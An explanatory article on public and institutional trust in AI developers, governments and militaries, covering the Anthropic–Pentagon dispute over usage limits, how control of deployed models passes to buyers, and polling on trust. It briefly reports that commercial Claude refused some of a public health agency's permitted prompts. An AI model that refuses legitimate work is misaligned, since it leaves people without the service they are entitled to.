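# Trust in AI companies, governments and militaries to use powerful AI well

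## Who builds powerful AI, who uses it, and what trusting them means

Powerful AI is AI that can do much of the work of skilled people, including research, coding, intelligence analysis and planning, at large scale. A few private companies build most of it, governments and armed forces buy it from them, and rival states want it too. The same system that helps a laboratory look for new drugs can help a ministry search the messages of a whole population, so who controls it matters a good deal. People disagree about who should control it, and pollsters mostly find that the public does not widely trust any of these groups.

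### The developers and their government customers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main American ones in late 2026 are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. These four companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Chinese firms have instead spread open models around the world, which outsiders can run and modify because they can obtain the weights. In response, US officials increasingly regard American open models as a strategic necessity, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

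The best-documented state customer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) lists contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In May 2026 the department opened its classified networks to eight companies, which the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here largely because they own the data centres on which models run. Anthropic is not on the list because the department had excluded it that spring after a dispute over limits on military use. The department's own AI portal is widely used, with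 more than 2 million users in one week according to Graham's September 2026 article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Civilian agencies buy the same products. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that had access to Claude until February 2026, when President Trump told them to stop using it. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit Anthropic then brought. Other governments buy and build AI too, but lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests have made more of the American record public.

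### From training to use: the case of Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security customers, and the Pentagon began using it in March 2025. Because of the lawsuit, how it got from Anthropic to military commanders is unusually well documented, and neither side disputes the main facts.

Anthropic trains the model and controls the weights at that stage. It has the most power to refuse then, because it can decline to sell. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party.

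Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and those refusals remain when customers use the product. This training is imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Military buyers have wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains the phrase.

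Anthropic then gives the model to the department or to one of its main contractors, such as the data-analysis company Palantir. Cloud providers and the department run security tests and evaluations on each new model before it goes into service. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, and the department can reject a model at this stage. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, and cannot see what users type into it. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The company hosting the model can presumably shut it down, though its contract governs when it may do so.

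Anthropic retains a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models. The military version was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company might never find out if an operator broke the rules.

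Procurement officials sign AI contracts for the Defense Department. They can reject a supplier's terms by changing supplier, but this is slow when the department relies on a single model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract let the department use the product for anything the law permits, a term usually called "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not drop its two remaining limits, and the department moved its work elsewhere. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, as saying in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, more than six months after the order to leave. Michael also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

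Commanders give the orders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He may also know little about those decisions. When Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

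Two federal courts considered how much influence a developer keeps over a model after handing it over, and their answers sound opposed. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The appeals court in Washington, ruling a month later under a different statute, thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The rulings differ less on the facts than in their outcomes. The developer's influence lies in how it trains the current version and whether it supplies the next one, and the courts disagreed about how much danger that leaves.

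OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract under which the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates their safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company can also terminate the contract if the government breaks it. OpenAI therefore has a technical check on how its models are used, while Anthropic had only a written one. However, the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and several of its limits apply only where existing law or department policy already requires them. Outsiders cannot judge how the oversight works in practice because the government blacked out that entire section before releasing the contract.

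Google kept less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Under the contract wording in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, the company has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. With an open model, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, the buyer can inspect and modify the system, and the developer's technical control largely ends on delivery.

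### What it means to trust one of these actors

At each handover, someone starts to depend on people they cannot fully watch. The developer cannot see the prompts, the department runs what Michael called a "black box", and the public sees very little of either. When the government had to explain what set Anthropic apart from other suppliers, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the only factor left was "trust", a word that can mean several things.

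*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, gives the most useful definition of trust here, "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk of harm whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Trustworthiness is whether the other party deserves that trust. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest officials, so a survey that measures trust does not show whether it is deserved.

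People can use a product without trusting its maker. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when someone else will punish the other side for cheating. One US official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Those staff will be counted in the usage figures whatever they think of the companies. People can also predict what someone will do without trusting them. For example, employees keep quiet when they can predict that their boss will punish whoever brings bad news.

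What makes an actor seem trustworthy? Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposals to three grounds.

- Ability is competence in a particular domain. It does not carry over: a company may be excellent at training models and poor at guarding them.
- Benevolence is good will towards the person who is doing the trusting, beyond any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable. A firm that follows the rule of profit at any cost is consistent, but most people would not credit it with integrity.

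The three grounds for trust can vary independently. A security service that can search every phone record in the country without error, and uses this skill to follow opposition politicians, has high ability and low benevolence. A company whose founders sincerely want to do good, but who leave the model weights on badly guarded servers, is benevolent but lacks ability. Better engineers would fix the company's problem but make the security service more dangerous, so it helps to identify which ground is missing before proposing a remedy.

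Observers are most likely to disagree about integrity, because it depends on whose principles count. Anthropic kept to its two limits even though doing so hurt it considerably. People who share the principle behind those limits will see that as integrity. Hegseth, who holds that elected leaders and their appointees should make such decisions, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

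The scheme needs some adapting to fit companies and states. Mayer and colleagues built it for one person trusting another inside an organisation, whereas a government is made up of thousands of people and its leaders change. Trusting a ministry with a permanent capability also means trusting its future officials. An organisation's benevolence may also depend on who is affected. An army may mean well by its own country's citizens and not at all by people across the border, and a developer may care more about its customers than about the people those customers watch.

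### Four questions that people run together

Deciding whom to trust with powerful AI involves at least four separate questions: who should develop it, who should use it, who should regulate it, and who should decide when these groups disagree. Debates often reduce these to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. But a person can consistently think that private companies are the most able builders, that only a state should be allowed to use AI in war, and that neither should write its own rules.

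In practice, these roles overlap. Under the 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained, the developers agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of frontier models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the outlet that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. She also thinks companies lack the standing to set limits on how a state fights, because she regards such decisions as obligations of the state.

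In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon were answering different questions. Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief, not a supplier, decides how the military uses AI. Amodei conceded that, and argued partly about regulation. He wrote to the department that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it seems to. Congress is the obvious body to fill that gap, but in April 2026 Axios found it far from passing any limits on military AI, and for now contracts set many of the limits that legislation would.

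There is no settled answer to who decides when the parties disagree. In 2026 they first negotiated, then the Pentagon used its purchasing powers, and then the dispute went to court. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent, but the comparison is only partly useful. The American government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it has owned its warheads ever since. Developer, user and regulator were branches of one state, so the argument was mostly about how far to trust governments. By contrast, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, described AI to Axios as a technology "being built wholly in the private sector". Nor is the state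 the customer these companies most need. The revenue Anthropic says it gave up by refusing firms with Chinese Communist Party links is larger than the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon award. Unlike a warhead, the same AI can also serve both civilian and military users. The public health agency and the armed forces both used versions of Claude.

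## What surveys show about trust in companies, governments and the military

In the main surveys since 2018, most Americans have not expressed confidence in any company, government body or armed service to handle AI. Other results appear to conflict. Companies rank ahead of the federal government in some polls and far behind it in others, and the military has scored both 49% and 14%. Much of the apparent conflict arises because people answer differently when asked who should develop AI, who would use it responsibly, who can regulate it and who should have the final say.

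### The 2018 baseline

The first detailed survey, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), took place in June 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults online. Two charitable funders, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, paid for the work. Respondents rated their confidence in various actors "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to none. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in tech companies. Each person rated only five actors, chosen at random from 15, so roughly 670 people judged each one, and gaps of a point or two between actors could easily be due to chance.

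On a separate question about confidence in actors to "manage the development and use of AI", 41% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies and only 26% in the federal government. The military appeared only in the question about developing AI, and the federal government, under that name, only in the one about managing it. The survey therefore did not measure trust in the military to manage AI, even though armed forces mostly use models that someone else has built.

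People also trusted "tech companies" to manage AI more than they trusted any of the large companies by name. They trusted Facebook least, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it at all. The survey ran a few weeks after Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, but Zhang and Dafoe had found the same distrust in a pilot study a year earlier.

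AI researchers trusted the US military much less than the public did. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of the two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They asked how much respondents would trust each organisation to act in the public's interest if it could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, compared with the public's 1.56 in the 2018 survey. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with averages of 1.74 and 1.06.

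The researchers' support for military work varied with the type of work. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), they averaged −1.3 for colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without human control, −0.3 for surveillance tools and 0.5 for military logistics. If their employer began working on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse after some 3,000 employees signed a petition against it, and 59% of the researchers supported that decision.

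This comparison has weaknesses. The public answered a question about developing AI, while the researchers answered a broader one about shaping its use. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. The researchers also had no special knowledge of how armed forces behave. Still, a small difference in wording can't easily explain a gap of 0.83 on a three-point scale, and the researchers' views matter because companies need them to build anything for the military.

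### Companies and the federal government today

Recent polls show low trust in both companies and government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a poll taken from 17 to 23 February 2026, in which 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" and 67% had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Pew's method is among the stronger ones because it recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection (Pew Research Center, 2025).

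Anthropic paid for a much larger survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government, 19% state and local government, 20% international bodies and 43% independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). People could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to more than 100%. The sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points, but a large sample does not correct for bias from the wording of a question or from who joins online panels.

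Institutions rank differently in polls on narrower questions. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) used a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults from 6 May 2026 that covered 16 kinds of people and institution. The score for each is the share of respondents who thought it could be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who thought it could not. AI companies scored −14, law enforcement −16 and the federal government −28. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends scored above zero. AI companies scored +11 among people earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

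The government does much better when the question is who should settle disputes. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults from 18 to 29 June, 49% wanted the US government to have final authority over AI safety decisions when there is a dispute, while only 15% wanted AI companies to have it. The survey ran during a later quarrel between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a new model. When Verasight asked which of the two people trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither.

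The most recent figures are from the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not much or none. Among all respondents, 45% chose "none at all".

Another poll included the military among the possible answers. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,976 adults, conducted on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. An independent scientific or ethics review board was the most trusted body on AI decisions, with 22%. The military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% of respondents were not sure whom to trust.

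The table sets these results side by side. The percentages show trust or confidence unless the row states otherwise.

| Survey | Task in the question | Form of answer | Companies | Federal government | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Develop AI | Rate each actor | 44% | No figure | 49% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Manage AI | Rate each actor | 41% | 26% | No question |
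| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | Make decisions about AI | Several answers possible | 15% | 20% | No question |
| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | Companies: develop and use AI; government: regulate it | Rate each actor (share with little or no confidence) | 59% | 67% | No question |
| Morning Consult, Feb 2026 | Make decisions about AI | Pick one | 14% | No figure | 14% |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Use AI responsibly | Trust minus distrust | −14 | −28 | No question |
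| Verasight, June 2026 | Have the final say on safety | Pick one | 15% | 49% | No question |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | No task named | Rate company leaders | 24% | No figure | No figure |

### Why the order changes with the question

The government's scores vary the most. It ranks last of 16 when people judge who uses AI responsibly, but far ahead of companies when they choose who should have the final say. These views are compatible because the question about the final say is mostly about who has the right to decide, rather than who will behave well. Someone may expect federal agencies to use AI badly and still think that a private firm has no right to overrule an elected government.

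In the Anthropic survey, only 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, yet 71% wanted it involved in developing and regulating AI. Support for government involvement is therefore weak evidence of trust in government. It may even result from distrust of AI companies.

The military's 49% in 2018 and 14% in 2026 are not comparable because respondents answered in different formats. In 2018 people rated each actor separately, so one respondent could express confidence in the military, the universities and Microsoft. In 2026 they chose a single favourite. If 49 out of 100 people have a fair amount of confidence in the military, but all 49 have slightly more in an ethics review board, the military gets no votes from them in a pick-one poll. It could also get votes from people who have little confidence in it but regard the other choices as worse. The 14% is therefore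 compatible with trust in the military having risen, fallen or stayed the same since 2018. The task also changed, from developing AI to making decisions about it.

There is little direct evidence of how far Americans now trust their armed forces with AI. Pew, Anthropic, Laughlin and Verasight did not include the military among the institutions they asked about. Laughlin's list includes Hollywood, retailers and banks, but its closest entry to the military is law enforcement. Apart from a separate survey of national security practitioners, the best evidence on the military therefore comes from questions about particular uses of AI.

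Labels still affect companies' trust scores too, though the pattern has changed since 2018. Laughlin also reports Morning Consult's tracking of whether people trust each of ten leading AI brands "to do the right thing". In April 2026, trust in these brands exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 points, while "AI companies" as a group scored −14 a few days later. This is partly because an average of 58% had no opinion of a given brand, and people can distrust the industry without having heard of a particular company.

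Comparisons over time need the same care, even with a single pollster. Pew's February 2026 figure for Americans with little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively was 67%, about five points higher than the 62% it found with the same question in 2024. Pew's international survey in spring 2025 found that 47% of Americans distrusted their government to do this. That survey asked about trust rather than confidence, so the 20-point difference from the 2026 figure is not a reliable measure of change.

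### How the parties changed places

That five-point change combines larger, opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Pew counts people who lean towards a party with its members.

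Opinion about companies shifted in the same way. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in them fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%, so the national figure was 59% in both years. Laughlin found a similar split in the brand figures, where Democratic trust fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026 and Republican trust stayed near 18. Company leaders had been dealing closely with the new administration, and some Democrats may have come to see the industry as part of it, but none of these polls tested that explanation.

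Many people who rate "the government" are probably rating whoever runs it. This complicates any plan that depends on public trust in a state body, because much of that trust may shift from one party's supporters to the other's at the next election. Even so, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans in Verasight's June survey still wanted the government to have the final say on AI safety, although most people in both parties had told Pew four months earlier that they had little confidence in it as a regulator.

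### Other countries, and support for joint control

Distrust of government on AI is unusually strong in the United States. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the results. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share, 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). The share was 39% in Britain, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. Some of the differences between countries may arise because people in some places hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust their government.

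In Pew's survey from the same spring, a higher share of Americans, 44%, trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, and 43% trusted the European Union to do so. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, median trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A state-led American project would therefore start with a poor reputation at home and abroad, though a Chinese project's would be worse.

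The widest survey by number of countries is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Its researchers questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). KPMG, a consulting firm that collaborated on the study, advises clients on AI. More than half of the respondents were unwilling to trust AI itself, but people may judge its owners differently. The study also measured confidence in various bodies "to develop and use AI". A person who would trust a hospital to use AI but not to build it could not answer this combined item accurately. Stanford HAI notes that the online samples overrepresent educated city-dwellers in some emerging economies, such as Nigeria.

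People who trust neither companies nor their own government very much may prefer some form of shared control. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) tested this in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* by surveying 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025, through a panel run by RAND, the research organisation where all three work. They asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as the systems become more capable. Respondents chose one answer from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

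The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, which may be right, but the answer could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. The list also left out independent experts, who came first in both the Anthropic and Morning Consult surveys, so some people may not have found the answer they wanted.

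RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers other questions from the same survey. It reports that 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. RAND initiated the work and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

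Sargent and colleagues then used a statistical model to relate these attitudes to people's choice of institution, holding age, income and sex constant. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. For each extra point of concern about China, their odds of choosing the US government were about 14% higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were 11% higher. People who worry mainly about safety therefore lean towards international control, and those who worry mainly about China lean towards American control, though many people worry about both.

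Support for joint control of AI shrinks when a question mentions what it would require. *AI Governance*, a study by the AI policy organisation Fathom, reports that 83% of Americans support slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) until its risks are better understood. Respondents split almost evenly when the question specifies international coordination to manage the slowdown, and support drops further when the question makes clear that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, found majorities in favour of multilateral cooperation. This result should be read alongside Fathom's, because people can easily support cooperation while they assume it requires no concessions. In the Anthropic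 survey, 20% trusted international bodies, the same share as trusted the US government.

### Military uses, and limits set by the seller

Public support for specific military uses of AI depends on how directly they involve killing. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. It found that 36% supported "the military using AI to select military targets" and 51% opposed it. For military use of AI in "surveillance for security purposes", 45% were in support and 44% were opposed.

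Views on AI targeting differed by party and age. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Among the youngest adults, born from 1997 onwards, 69% were opposed. The oldest group, born before 1946, was narrowly in favour. Young people use AI the most, so their opposition is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity.

In the Morning Consult poll for ITIF, 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% in each party. This is consistent with a sizeable minority accepting AI targeting, because software can propose a target for an officer to approve or reject. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them.

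Wording again affected the answers on surveillance. Opinion was evenly divided when Quinnipiac asked about surveillance "for security purposes", a phrase that contains a justification. When Morning Consult asked about AI-powered mass surveillance, 54% called it too dangerous and 30% thought it necessary for safety. Many people appear to accept surveillance of suspects but not of everyone, since 46% said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant.

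Several pollsters also asked who should set the limits, as the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic over its two restrictions on military use. In a poll of 1,563 adult citizens for The Economist from 6 to 9 March (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 44% thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them any way it wants (YouGov, 2026). On 25 February, before the Pentagon formally penalized Anthropic, Morning Consult found that 53% preferred letting companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% preferred making companies give the military full access.

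Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Of these voters, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology whether or not the company agrees, and 23% wanted the two sides to compromise. When Change Research described the dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Voters from military families also favoured Anthropic, by 44% to 35%.

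All three pollsters found companies ahead by 19 to 25 points. But few respondents can have known much about the dispute. In the Morning Consult poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about it and only 12% had heard a lot. Two months later, according to Laughlin, around three-quarters of Americans either did not know Anthropic or had no opinion of it. Most respondents who sided with Anthropic were reacting to a description the pollster had just given them.

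Some of those descriptions were not neutral. The Pentagon was demanding the right to any lawful use, but YouGov summarised this as "any way it wants", omitting the limit to lawful use. Advocacy groups were less neutral. Demand Progress (2026), a campaigning organisation, had pollsters ask 1,251 likely voters whether the government should be able to compel companies to provide "unrestricted access" to AI for military operations. 53% were opposed, rising to 66% when the access was for analysing citizens' personal data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, published a poll in which three-quarters of respondents supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. These findings point in the same direction as the others, but both groups were campaigning for the result they got, so their percentages deserve less weight than YouGov's.

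Wording can also shift results within a single poll. When Morning Consult asked whether technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, 67% agreed. Support fell to 53% when the alternative was full military access for the sake of national security. The poll also asked about the government's penalty against Anthropic. Among respondents aware of the dispute, 50% called the penalty overreach and 35% called it necessary. The memo's summary gives 47% and 29%, presumably for all respondents.

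Republican answers varied the most between polls. In the Morning Consult survey, 43% of Republicans would let companies restrict their technology, compared with 24% in the YouGov poll. In the Change Research poll, whose description named Hegseth, 14% sided with Anthropic and 62% with him. Change Research says support for Anthropic held across party lines, but that doesn't match its own Republican figures. The dispute was becoming more partisan during those two weeks, so the dates may explain some of the difference. Names probably explain some of it too. Verasight tested the effect of a name on support for a different proposal, which would transfer half the stock of AI companies to a public fund. It told a random subset of respondents that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, 59% supported the plan without his name and 48% with it.

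These results seem to conflict with Verasight's finding that 49% want the government to have the final say on safety. In March people favoured a company's right to restrict the government, but in June they favoured the government's authority over companies. Both results may reflect many respondents siding with whoever would restrict AI. In the June survey, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous AI system. If so, neither the company nor the Pentagon can count on public support in general, and opinion would turn against a company that wanted to release something the government considered unsafe.

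### Distrust as evidence about the actors

It is hard to tell from these low scores whether companies and governments deserve distrust, partly because a single answer can cover several complaints. Zhang and Dafoe noted that their questions concerned only the public interest and suggested that later surveys should separate competence, transparency and honesty, but few have done so. When Pew asks about regulating AI "effectively", people who think officials do not understand the technology and people who think officials would abuse it can both answer "not too much".

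Some questions isolate one reason for trust or distrust. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI development is led by people or organisations "that represent your interests", which comes close to measuring perceived benevolence alone. Only 5% said it was, and 47% said it was not. In Verasight's survey, only 9% believed that AI companies propose regulation in a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies. People who hold the latter view would give Anthropic little credit even for publishing the 15% figure, since the company also used its report to promote its own plan for mandatory safety testing.

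Much of this distrust is probably not firmly held. In the Quinnipiac poll, 46% said they did not know enough to say whether AI's leaders represent them. In Laughlin's report, 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that the companies are run by people who are not trustworthy. Most people agreed with neither statement.

People who are more familiar with AI do not consistently trust these institutions more or less than others do. Of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 64% thought its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who knew hardly anything. Yet in Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did. Knowing about AI may make people warier while using it makes them more comfortable,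 or the two may attract different kinds of people. Machine-learning researchers are the best-informed group in any of these surveys, but their knowledge of algorithms gives them no inside knowledge of how a defence ministry keeps its promises.

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans became less distrustful of the government as a regulator of AI, while Democrats became more distrustful. Some of them may have had sound reasons, since a new administration can deserve more or less trust than the last. But the surveys cannot distinguish those reasons from party loyalty, which makes it even harder to treat distrust as a judgment of an institution's conduct.

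People can distrust the institutions involved in AI without opposing the technology. Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in the various actors did not predict whether a person supported developing AI. Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, had found that people who distrusted the institutions involved were less willing to accept the product. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, although trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then declined.

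The surveys establish that people want someone other than the developer to check the work. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down. In June, 89% told Verasight that independent third parties should review the most powerful models, including 87% of Republicans. When respondents to Anthropic's survey picked the measures most likely to make AI serve humanity's interests, the most common choice, at 47%, was to hold companies legally liable for harm. The pollsters had different sponsors and the partisan gaps were small, so the evidence of support for outside checks is firmer than the evidence for any ranking of institutions. However, these results only show what the public would accept. Most respondents have never had the chance to examine whether a company guards its model weights or an agency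 obeys its own rules on surveillance.

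## How AI companies could misuse what they build

An AI company can do serious harm even if nobody there intends it. Managers who need revenue may loosen a model's safeguards, and the company's lobbyists may weaken the rules that would have prevented this. A company could also misuse a model deliberately, most easily one that nobody outside the company has seen. How likely these harms are depends on the pressures AI companies face and on who has the power to stop them.

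### Revenue and safeguards

Developers commit to enormous spending on computing power years before they know what they will earn. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish its finances in an S-1, the filing US regulators require for a public share sale, before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud computing contracts. It has promised $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, both of which own shares in it.

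The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But its revenue over the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion, so it has to keep growing very fast to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

Safeguards can slow that growth. A model that refuses too many requests annoys paying customers, as the public health agency's trouble with Claude showed. Loosening a filter quickly helps sales, while the harm may come later and fall on people who never bought the product. Executives and staff decide how a company trains and moderates its model, and the board may never hear of a particular change.

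Some insiders have said that commercial pressure outweighed safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do. One departing employee's view is limited evidence, although Leike had seen the decisions being made.

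There is also evidence of restraint. In September 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release the model widely but limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first. This caution was fairly cheap, because OpenAI could still sell most of the product.

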